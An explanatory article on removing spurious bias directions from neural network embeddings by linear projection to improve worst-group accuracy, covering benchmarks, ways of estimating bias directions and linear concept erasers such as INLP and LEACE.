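# Removing spurious bias directions from neural embeddings by linear projection for group robustness

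## What does it mean to project a bias out of an embedding?

In a neural network that classifies photographs or online comments, most of the layers turn the input into a list of numbers, or vector, called an *embedding*, and a last linear layer computes the class scores from it. Training often leaves misleading cues in the embedding, such as the scenery behind an animal or the mention of a religion in a comment, alongside the useful ones. Projection methods look for the directions in embedding space along which a misleading cue varies and remove them with a linear map. The aim is higher accuracy on inputs for which relying on the cue would lead to the wrong class.

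Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The *task label* y, the class the model should predict, is waterbird or landbird. The *bias attribute* a, a property that correlates with the label in the data but should not decide the prediction, is the background, which is water or land. In the training photographs, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. This is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere, since a mallard on a forest path is still a waterbird.

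Each combination of a label and a background forms a *group*, which makes four. The correlation holds in the two majority groups and fails in the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Suppose a classifier produces the following results on 1,000 test photographs (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
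| Waterbird on water | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 94.2%, but it misclassifies three out of five waterbirds on land. Misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only two points. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 40% here.

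Real networks behave much like this. Using standard training, which minimises the average loss regardless of group (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The network fitted the training photographs perfectly in every group and failed only on new images. The gap depends a good deal on the training procedure. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned standard training for the worst group on held-out data and reached 85.5% on the same benchmark. A reported gain from projection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

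A model can also show the problem without training on these photographs. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, can classify images *zero-shot*, meaning without any training on the task, by comparing an image's embedding with embeddings of class descriptions. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested one version of CLIP on Waterbirds in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, and it scored 80.7% on average and 27.9% on the worst group.

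### Deleting a direction

Take an embedding x and a *bias direction* v, a vector along which the bias attribute varies, scaled to length 1. The dot product v·x measures how far x extends along v. Subtracting exactly that much of v gives

x′ = x − (v·x)v

Nothing of v remains, because v·x′ = v·x − (v·x)(v·v) = 0 when v·v = 1. Whatever is perpendicular to v stays as it was, and two embeddings that differed only along v now coincide. (For a v of some other length, one divides the subtracted term by v·v.)

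A two-dimensional example shows the effect on a classifier. Suppose the background varies along v = (0.8, 0.6), with positive values for water, and the kind of bird varies along u = (−0.6, 0.8), with positive values for waterbirds. The last layer computes a score w·x for an embedding x, with weights w = (0.2, 1.4), and a positive score means "waterbird". Since w = v + u, the score gives the background and the kind of bird equal weight.

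| Photograph | x | Score | x′ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1.0, 2.0) | 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | (−2.2, −0.4) | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Landbird on water | (2.2, 0.4) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | −1 |
| Landbird on land | (−1.0, −2.0) | −3 | (0.6, −0.8) | −1 |

For the waterbird on land, v·x = 0.8 × (−2.2) + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −2, so the projection adds 2v and gives (−0.6, 0.8), the same point as for the waterbird on water. Both minority groups, previously misclassified, are now classified correctly. The majority groups are still classified correctly, but with smaller margins, because the background no longer adds to their scores. On noisy data, the smaller margins would cause some errors in these groups, which is one reason average accuracy can fall while worst-group accuracy rises.

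In this example, u and v are perpendicular, so deleting v leaves the bird signal intact. If they were not, deleting v would also remove some of the bird signal. *Oblique* projections are meant to avoid this loss by deleting one subspace while keeping another that is not perpendicular to it.

A bias attribute may vary along several directions, which together span a *bias subspace*. Choose k perpendicular unit vectors that span it and make them the columns of a matrix V. The projection becomes

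x′ = (I − VVᵀ)x

where I is the identity matrix. With the single v above, I − VVᵀ has the rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). A matrix P of this form is an *orthogonal projection*: it is symmetric, and P² = P, so applying it twice does no more than applying it once. It also sends each embedding to the nearest point of the subspace that excludes the bias, as *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) explains, so no other route out of the bias subspace changes the embedding less. The columns of V do have to be perpendicular. If one subtracts two slanted directions in turn, the second subtraction generally puts a little of the first direction back.

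Because P is symmetric, w·(Px) = (Pw)·x. Projecting the embeddings while keeping the last layer frozen is therefore equivalent to removing the bias component from that layer's weights; in the example, Pw is u. Some methods do only this. Others fit a new linear classifier to the projected embeddings, as in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024). The new classifier can put more weight on the directions that remain. Both approaches require first estimating v from labelled examples or verbal descriptions.

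### The linear subspace assumption

The formulas remove a bias only if it lies in a linear subspace. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* calls this the linear bias subspace hypothesis and traces it to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), who studied gender in word embeddings. They used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, one per word, trained on Google News. They computed difference vectors for ten pairs such as she–he and woman–man, and a single direction accounted for most of the variance among them. On the she–he axis, "homemaker" and "nurse" were the occupations closest to "she", and "maestro" and "skipper" were the closest to "he".

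Bolukbasi and colleagues then projected the gender direction out of words that ought to be neutral and rescaled the results to length 1. They exempted words like "brother", whose meaning includes gender. Benjamin Schmidt had independently proposed a simpler method, which removes gender from the entire embedding. Methods for classifiers usually project every input, as Schmidt's does.

Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, projected the difference between the vectors for "himself" and "herself" out of another set of word embeddings. Before the projection, the gender association of 62 occupations correlated at 0.57 with the mix of men and women in those jobs in the United Kingdom. Afterwards the correlation was 0.18 and no longer statistically significant. But male names had also been closer to words about work and female names closer to words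 about family, and the projection reduced that gap by only 37.5% on one list of names and 66% on a longer one. A fair amount of gender information evidently lay outside the direction they removed.

The bias that remains may be non-linear, or it may be spread over further linear directions. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, pointed out that the 2016 method had assumed linearity without testing it. They built a non-linear version and concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well. Their result gives the linear view some support, but it compares two versions of the same procedure, which could perform equally well because both leave bias behind. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that Gonen and Goldberg had already questioned in 2019 how well the original version works.

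The linear representation hypothesis is the broader idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. Its strong form, that *all* features are linear, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that *some* features are linear, is nearly impossible to refute. The survey concludes that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The result can depend even on which feature is chosen. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, takes much the same view and treats linearity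 as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Projection at the last layer needs only a narrower assumption because that layer is linear and so, as Holstege and colleagues observe, cannot use non-linear traces of the bias attribute in a two-class task. The assumption that the network represents task features and bias features separately is more likely to cause problems. Holstege and colleagues adopt it for their own method but warn that training may have mixed the two or discarded one, although several experiments have found that networks trained on spuriously correlated data tend to learn both.

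### The benchmarks and the people behind the groups

Most experiments in this field use one or more of the same four datasets. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the size of every group in them.

| Benchmark | Task label | Bias attribute | Smallest training group | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 56 waterbirds on land | 4,795 |
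| CelebA | blond hair or not | female or male | 1,387 blond men | 162,770 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mentions a demographic identity or not | 12,731 toxic comments with no such mention | 269,038 |
| MultiNLI | second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither | negation word in the second sentence or not | 1,521 pairs where it follows and contains a negation | 206,175 |

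Waterbirds was made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. This let its makers choose the strength of the correlation and give each kind of bird equally many land and water backgrounds in the test set. Some of its labels are wrong. The correlations in the other three datasets come from their sources. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and Idrissi and colleagues found that 24.2% of the women in its training set are blond but only 2.0% of the men. In MultiNLI, crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair and often used "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" to write a contradiction. As a result, 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

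CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles, differs from the other datasets because mentioning an identity is only a weak cue for toxicity. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of those that don't. Minority groups, meaning those that go against the correlation, are also not always small here. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity are one such group, and they make up a third of the training set.

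Some papers use a second grouping of the dataset, which the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) introduced. It combines each of eight identities with each of the two labels to make 16 overlapping groups. According to *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), the smallest group in the training set has 1,045 toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. Worst-group scores under the two groupings are not comparable, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses.

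Mistaking a gull for a sparrow harms no one, but the groups in CelebA and CivilComments describe people, and a low worst-group accuracy there means that errors are concentrated on some of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example from web search. Their embedding placed computing terms closer to male names, so a search engine that used it could rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages differed only in the name.

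*WILDS* reports that comment-moderation models wrongly flagged 27.8% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 7.4% of those that mention Christians, even though their training balanced toxic and non-toxic comments. The groups are based on what a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. Part of the difference may come from noisier labels, since annotators may disagree more about some subjects than others. Under standard training, the worst errors were missed toxic comments. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but the model caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. Worst-group accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly flagged harmless comments and missed toxic ones, though a moderator may well want to weigh them differently.

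## How is a bias direction estimated from examples?

Researchers usually estimate the bias direction v by comparing the embeddings of two sets of examples. The choice of examples matters at least as much as the calculation, and the literature on this choice uses "harmful" and "helpful" in two ways.

Within a class, training examples from the majority group are *bias-aligned* and those from the minority group are *bias-conflicting*. In research on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example were given more weight, an example is *harmful* if extra weight on it would raise the model's loss on a chosen test case, and *helpful* if it would lower that loss. These definitions differ from the everyday sense in which bias-aligned examples might be called harmful and bias-conflicting ones helpful.

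The two usages don't always match. For a test photograph of a waterbird over water, the training photographs of waterbirds over water are helpful in the influence sense, since the shortcut the model learns from them gives the right answer. If the test photograph shows a waterbird over land, the same training photographs help the model learn what waterbirds look like but also strengthen its reliance on water. "Aligned" and "conflicting" avoid the ambiguity because they don't depend on a test case.

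### Four estimators

Let the bias attribute a be 1 for water and 0 for land.

| Estimator | Estimated direction | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled difference in means | mean embedding where a = 1, minus mean embedding where a = 0 | a |
| Within-class difference in means | the same subtraction, using examples of one class only | a and y |
| Linear probe | weight vector of a linear classifier that predicts a from the embedding | a, plus y to stay within one class |
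| Paired differences | leading right singular vectors of a matrix whose rows are the differences between paired embeddings | pairs that differ only in a |

The pooled difference is the simplest estimate. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection, which projects out this difference, in 2022. For attributes with more than two values, such as the identities in CivilComments, spectral attribute removal uses the leading singular vectors of the covariance between embeddings and bias labels. The two methods are equivalent when the attribute has only two values.

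Because most water photographs show waterbirds, the pooled difference also includes some of the bird signal. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the background varied along v = (0.8, 0.6). If 95% of the photographs with each background show the matching bird, the pooled difference points along (0.48, 0.88), which is 24 degrees from v.

Limiting the comparison to waterbirds, over water versus over land, gives (1.0, 2.0) − (−2.2, −0.4) = (3.2, 2.4), exactly four times v. Both sets show waterbirds, so the bird signal cancels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give this reason for staying within one class and add that both sets must be representative of the class. If the waterbirds over land were mostly ducks and those over water mostly gulls, the difference would also contain duck and gull features.

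Delzer and Bender also describe a projection called P-ClArC that suits a frozen model. It finds v within one class and then computes

x′ = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

where z is the mean embedding of that class's examples without the bias attribute. Plain projection sets the component along v to zero, a value the later layers may never have met in training. P-ClArC sets it to the value of an average clean example, so that clean examples change little.

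### Probes and pairs

The weights of a linear probe that best predict an attribute need not point along the direction in which the attribute varies. For a least-squares probe without regularisation, the weight vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two mean embeddings and Σ is the covariance within the two sets. Suppose the background shifts only the first of two coordinates, and both coordinates carry noise with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The difference in means points along (1, 0), which is the correct direction, but the probe's weights point along (1, −0.8), almost 39 degrees off, because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first.

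Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested whether this matters in real networks. Their alternative to the probe divides the covariance between embeddings and attribute labels by the variance of the labels. For a binary attribute, this equals the difference in means, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) also shows. To find the true direction, they added artefacts to the data, such as timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, then embedded the same images with and without the artefact and took the difference between the embeddings. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 image network, the difference in means aligned better with the true direction than the probe did, although the probe separated the two sets better.

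Pahde and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated direction. In the VGG16 network with the timestamps, the timestamp region accounted for 62% of the decision without the penalty, 26% when the direction was estimated by the difference in means, and between 54% and 60% when it was estimated by four kinds of probe. The benefits were smaller and less uniform in the other networks. On the skin images with real sticking plasters, every estimator gave similar accuracy. Because these experiments penalised the direction and did not project it out, they are better evidence about the quality of the estimate than about what projection would achieve. Pahde and colleagues still recommend probes for deciding whether a concept is present in an input, since that task requires separating inputs that contain the concept from those that don't.

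Paired differences avoid the need for two representative sets. If two inputs differ only in the bias attribute, subtracting one embedding from the other cancels everything else. The word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues suit this method because their definitions differ mainly in gender. For images, one can paste an artefact into a photograph or replace its background. With the differences as the rows of a matrix D, the singular value decomposition D = USVᵀ gives perpendicular directions, the columns of V, ordered by how much of the total squared difference each accounts for. The first k span the estimated bias subspace. Reversing the order of a pair changes only the sign of a row, so these directions stay the same. Subtracting the average row first, as standard principal component analysis does, would remove the shift that all pairs share.

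The meaning of the leading vectors depends on which attribute differs within each pair. In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, the pairs differ in the *target* attribute, so the leading k vectors span the subspace to keep, and anything perpendicular to it is treated as bias. In the project's tests, accuracy on bias-conflicting images gradually fell as k grew, because a larger subspace also retains more of the bias.

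### How noisy the estimates are

When the two sets differ greatly in size, most of the error in the within-class difference comes from the mean of the smaller set. Waterbirds has 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land and about 1,060 of waterbirds on water. If embeddings vary equally in both sets, the expected squared error of the difference is proportional to 1/56 + 1/1,060. The 56 photographs account for 95% of that error, so adding more photographs of waterbirds on water would barely reduce it.

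The number of dimensions makes this worse, because the errors in all coordinates add up. Suppose an embedding has 512 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a set. The error vector then has a typical length of √(512 × (1/56 + 1/1,060)), or about 3.1. If the true difference had length 3, the estimate would typically be some 46 degrees off. With 560 conflicting photographs, it would be about 21 degrees off. (The standard deviation and the true length are invented.)

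A pooled difference has much less sampling noise because both of its sets are large, but it can still be wrong. If the training data contained no conflicting photographs, the pooled difference would be the difference between waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so it could not separate bird from background. The within-class difference could not be computed in that case either.

Scarce data can also make a probe's direction unreliable. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers, which is more than the number of waterbirds in the training set. Many weight vectors then separate the two backgrounds perfectly, and regularisation determines which one training produces. Pahde and colleagues found that probe directions depended on the regularisation strength and even on the random seed, particularly with little data. Computing the difference in means requires no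 regularisation.

When examples are scarce, pairs help only if someone can create them. Matching each of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land with many photographs of waterbirds on water adds rows to D but no new information about waterbirds on land. The number of directions also cannot exceed the number of pairs, and with few pairs the later singular vectors mostly reflect quirks of individual pairs.

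Using more unlabelled examples does not always improve the estimate of a bias direction. In experiments reported in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (2024), the bias direction was the first principal component of unlabelled samples. It captured the most variance with 300 to 1,000 samples, and less with fewer than 100 or more than 1,000. The paper suggests that the drop above 1,000 occurs because larger samples bring in more unrelated variation.

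Choosing the layer, the number of directions or the regularisation also requires conflicting examples in the validation set. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods when such examples were severely scarce and found that the scarcity made these choices unreliable.

### Deleting a within-class difference from a trained model

Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, apply the within-class estimator to networks frozen after ordinary training. For one class, they subtract the mean activation of the under-represented images from that of the over-represented ones. For landbirds, this is the mean over images with land backgrounds minus the mean over images with water backgrounds.

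Gupta and colleagues use transformers, which turn an input into a sequence of vectors and update every vector layer by layer. One position, the class token, gathers information from the whole input, and the last linear layer uses only this token's final vector. The researchers compute the difference at this position in every layer, which gives one candidate direction per layer. They then choose the candidate that works best on a validation set and project it out of every position in every layer. In a second version, they remove a separate direction at each layer and position. Vectors from the middle to late layers worked best.

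They tested vision transformers on Waterbirds, CelebA and UTKFace. UTKFace is a set of 20,000 face photographs in which the task is to predict gender and the bias attribute is age. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and class that supplied the direction | Before | One direction everywhere | A direction for each layer and position |
|---|---|---|---|
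| Waterbirds, landbirds | 89.4 / 62.5 | 94.1 / 76.5 | 92.5 / 84.0 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds | 89.4 / 62.5 | 92.3 / 75.9 | 93.2 / 78.2 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 94.9 / 47.8 | 94.2 / 64.8 | 93.5 / 62.2 |
| UTKFace, men | 84.5 / 74.3 | 88.2 / 79.7 | 74.4 / 51.0 |
| UTKFace, women | 84.5 / 74.3 | 86.1 / 76.5 | 79.2 / 47.1 |

Removing a single direction raised worst-group accuracy by 2 to 17 points in every row and lowered average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was similar whichever class was used to estimate the direction, as expected if the background varies in the same way for both kinds of bird. Average accuracy also rose on Waterbirds, probably because the test set has balanced backgrounds.

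Gupta and colleagues conclude that the single direction gives the largest gains for the worst group. Their Waterbirds figures don't support this, since the layer-by-layer version did better there by 7.5 points with the landbird vectors. But that version is riskier, since it lowered worst-group accuracy on UTKFace by more than 20 points. They don't explain the drop, but deleting a different direction at each step creates many opportunities to remove information the task needs.

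They also ran BERT, a text network, on MultiNLI, but those results are hard to use. The reported baseline is identical to the CelebA baseline, and one worst-group accuracy (77.67%) is higher than the corresponding average (72.99%), which is impossible. The other results include no measure of spread over repeated runs and no comparison against random directions. The method needs no training, but it does need bias labels for the images used to compute the means and for a validation set used to identify the worst group.

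### Finding conflicting examples by influence

Bias labels are often missing. One substitute is to look for the training examples that behave as conflicting examples should, and influence functions offer a way to rank them. The influence of training example j on the loss at test example k is approximately

I(j, k) = −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H⁻¹∇L(j) estimates how far the parameters would move if example j counted slightly more, and the product with ∇L(k) converts that movement into a change in loss. A positive score marks j as harmful to k, and a negative score marks it as helpful.

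In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used these scores to find wrong labels. They took handwritten fours and nines, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and averaged each training image's influence over all misclassified test images. At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.4% of the others. The scores separated flipped labels from correct ones much less clearly on chest X-rays with 20% of the positive labels flipped. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that computing the Hessian for the last layer alone contributed to the weaker results on X-rays.

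A waterbird on land has a correct label, though, so success with wrong labels need not carry over. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, examined exactly this step. Self-influence takes the training example itself as the test case and estimates how much its own loss would rise if it were absent from training:

I(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A high score suggests that the rest of the data would lead the model to the wrong answer for z, which is true of mislabelled examples and should be true of conflicting ones. But when Jung and colleagues flagged as many examples as there were conflicting ones, usually fewer than 25% of those flagged were conflicting. Their explanation is that a seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull, so a fully trained model can partly recognise it from the other seagulls.

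To fix this, they compute the scores on a model that has learned little besides the bias. They stop training after five epochs, because networks tend to learn the easy misleading cue first, and they use a loss function that favours easy examples. Precision improved across their datasets. In a set of face photographs where most young people are women and most old people are men, the highest-scoring conflicting images showed boys and very elderly women. To filter out false positives, they take the 100 top-scoring examples of each class in three separately trained models and keep those that appear in all three lists.

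These studies use such rankings to select or reweight training examples, not to compute a projection. Jung and colleagues fine-tune the whole network on the selected examples. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) use a related attribution score to find the training examples that most hurt performance on the worst groups, then delete them and retrain. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.9% to 87.2%. *IFFair* (2025) describes a method that reweights training examples by their influence on each demographic group. One variant by Jain and colleagues computes a principal component, but in a space with one coordinate per training example, and only to guess which group a validation image belongs to.

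No published method appears to build the projection from influence-ranked examples. In principle, the flagged examples could replace the conflicting set in a within-class difference. Suppose a fraction p of them conflict, the rest are ordinary aligned examples, and nearly all unflagged examples are aligned. The expected difference is then p times the true one, so it is shorter but has the right direction. If p is 25%, keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio would take 16 times as many examples. However, the wrongly flagged examples are unlikely to be ordinary, because unusual images tend to get high influence scores. The estimated direction would probably tilt towards whatever makes those images unusual.

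### Finding the direction without bias labels

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use gradients to rank directions rather than examples. Their method needs a frozen image classifier and a held-out set with ordinary class labels. For each class, they collect the images the model assigns to it, cut them into patches and embed the patches. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates each embedding as a sum of a few shared *concept vectors* with non-negative weights. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they use ten concepts per class.

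To find out which concepts carry the bias, they look at the model's mistakes. For a misclassified image with embedding x, they leave the network's parameters alone and shift the embedding itself in the direction that lowers the loss:

x̃ = x − d∇L

Here the gradient is with respect to x, and d is the step size. Vitry and colleagues decompose x̃ into the same concepts and check which have switched on or off. For the class "waterbird", when the model misses a waterbird on land, the bird is already in the picture and the missing evidence is water, so the step tends to switch a water concept on. When the model mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step tends to switch the water concept off. A concept's score is the average of how often it switches on among missed waterbirds and how often it switches off among landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, each net of changes in the opposite direction.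 They treat concepts that score above 0.55 as bias.

They then subtract those concepts from each embedding, rescale the result to its original length and pass it to the frozen last layer. This resembles an orthogonal projection but differs because the amounts subtracted come from a non-negative fit and the concept vectors need not be perpendicular. As a control, they remove the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The figures are means over ten trained models.

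| Dataset | Concepts removed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | none | 82.1 ± 0.3 | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| Waterbirds | top-scoring | 86.4 ± 1.7 | 63.8 ± 4.0 |
| Waterbirds | random | 84.8 ± 1.4 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | none | 95.3 ± 0.1 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| CelebA | top-scoring | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| CelebA | random | 94.1 ± 1.2 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

Targeted removal raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, removing random concepts slightly lowered the score, which rules out the idea that removing any few concepts would help. The CelebA result is less certain. Random removal averaged 45.4% there, with a spread of 17.9 points, wide enough to include the 53.8% from targeted removal. Vitry and colleagues call the spreads standard errors, but ten percentages with that mean cannot have a standard error of 17.9,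 so the reported spreads are probably standard deviations. Even if they are, the targeted and random results on CelebA differ by only about 1.4 standard errors.

It is also uncertain what the method removed on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the activity of the top-scoring concepts correlated at 0.39 with the background, against 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the correlations with gender were 0.16 and 0.12. The patches behind the CelebA concepts showed hair, lips, eyes and foreheads. Vitry and colleagues think that each of these local cues carries part of the information about gender, so a decomposition into small patches cannot capture it in one direction. Some of the hair patches presumably also carry information about the task label.

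The scores use no bias labels, but the settings on Waterbirds relied on some knowledge of the bias. Vitry and colleagues chose the patch size, the number of concepts and the threshold partly by checking against masks that separate bird from background. They reused these settings unchanged on CelebA, so CelebA is the fairer test of how the method handles an unknown bias.

On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the digit, the method reduced worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which held-out set supplied the concepts. Random removal reduced accuracy more in each case, so the directions chosen using the scores had some relation to colour. Vitry and colleagues suggest that these directions also carried information about the shape of the digit. The scores also depend on the model's errors on the held-out set. If the model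 makes few errors there, the scores are based on little evidence, even if the model would fail badly on other data.

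## When is a bias attribute fully removed?

After projecting out an estimated bias direction, one can train a new linear classifier on the resulting embeddings to check whether it still predicts the bias attribute. If even the best linear classifier does no better than a constant guess, the embeddings *linearly guard* the attribute. Testing classifiers one at a time cannot prove this, but *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that it can be proved by comparing the average embeddings for each value of the attribute.

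### Linear guardedness

A linear classifier predicts the attribute a from an embedding x using the scores b + Wx. Linear guardedness holds if, for every convex loss function, no choice of W and b achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which gives every input the same scores. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to the mean embedding being the same for every value of a, and also to every coordinate of the embedding having zero covariance with a.

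For a binary attribute, the two simpler conditions are the same because

Cov(x, a) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the share of examples with a = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two mean embeddings.

Equal means imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average score. Among the examples with one value of a, the average score is b + Wμ, where μ is their mean embedding. If both values have the same mean embedding, predicting the constant score b + Wμ for every example gives an expected loss no higher than that of the original scores.

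The converse follows from the gradient of the logistic loss. At the best constant guess, the weights W are zero and the predicted probability is p, so the gradient with respect to W is −Cov(x, a). If this covariance is not zero, some small change in W gives a linear classifier with lower loss than the constant guess.

For a linear map P, Cov(Px, a) = P Cov(x, a), so the map produces guarded embeddings exactly when P Cov(x, a) = 0. The same condition applies to Px + b for any constant vector b, because adding a constant does not change the covariance.

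A linear classifier can still predict a guarded attribute accurately, because guardedness limits only the expected loss. Suppose that on some axis every land photograph lies at 0, while nine in ten water photographs lie at 1 and the rest lie at −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from this axis. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the photographs correctly if the two backgrounds are equally common. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, count misclassifications and warn that outliers can spoil a projection based on means for this reason. They also propose using the Tukey median, a central point less affected by outliers, but it takes too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions.

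The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared difference in means that remains on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. For ResNet-50 embeddings of the Waterbirds training set, that ratio is 2,048/4,795, or about 0.43, so a probe may well beat chance on new photographs.

### The linear erasers

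| Eraser | What it deletes | Guardedness on the fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| INLP (2020) | the weight vectors of successive linear probes | only once new probes fall to chance |
| RLACE (2022) | a subspace of preset size, found by adversarial training | often close, but not guaranteed |
| Mean projection (2022) | the difference in means | guaranteed |
| SAL (2023) | singular vectors of the covariance with the attribute | guaranteed if it deletes all that have non-zero singular values |
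| LEACE (2023) | the same subspace as full SAL, by an oblique projection | guaranteed, with the smallest average change |

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classifies INLP and RLACE as predictive erasers, because both train classifiers, and LEACE as a covariance-based eraser. Mean projection and SAL also fit the covariance-based category.

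*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, then projects the embeddings onto the nullspace of the probe's weights, the set of all vectors perpendicular to them. It repeats these steps on the projected embeddings until a new probe can no longer predict the attribute. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each encode part of the attribute.

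For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension. With standard regularisation, each new weight vector lies in the subspace left by earlier rounds, so the removed directions are perpendicular to each other and the rounds together are equivalent to one orthogonal projection.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that INLP generally needs 10 to 15 rounds. They attribute this to the probe, usually a support vector machine, which places its boundary to maximise the gap between the two sets. Only the points near that gap determine the weights, so the means of the two sets can remain far apart after the projection.

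The number of deleted dimensions grows quickly when the attribute has many values. Belrose and colleagues tried to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT embeddings with INLP. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions.

Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied INLP to CLIP and similar models in *IndicFairFace*. They collected equal numbers of face photographs for each region and gender across India's 36 states and union territories, and published 14,400 images, including altered copies. In several model families, five regions supplied roughly 45–50% of the 500 images closest to the prompt "Indian person", compared with the 14% expected if all regions were equally represented. Some north-eastern states appeared only one to three times.

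After the treatment, the variance between states in average similarity to the prompt fell by about 37%, while retrieval accuracy on other benchmarks fell by less than 1.5%. The states that had dominated now each supplied 5–7% of the images, and several previously underrepresented states each supplied 2–3%.

These gains cannot be credited to INLP alone. Mohsin and colleagues applied the projection only partially, by interpolating between the original and projected embeddings, then added a multiple of the prompt's embedding to restore lost similarity. In a simulated hiring test, one CLIP model matched 23.5% of faces from Mizoram to "Indian candidate" rather than "foreign candidate" before treatment and 100% after. The reported accuracies cover only Indian faces, so the added text vector could account for much of the increase.

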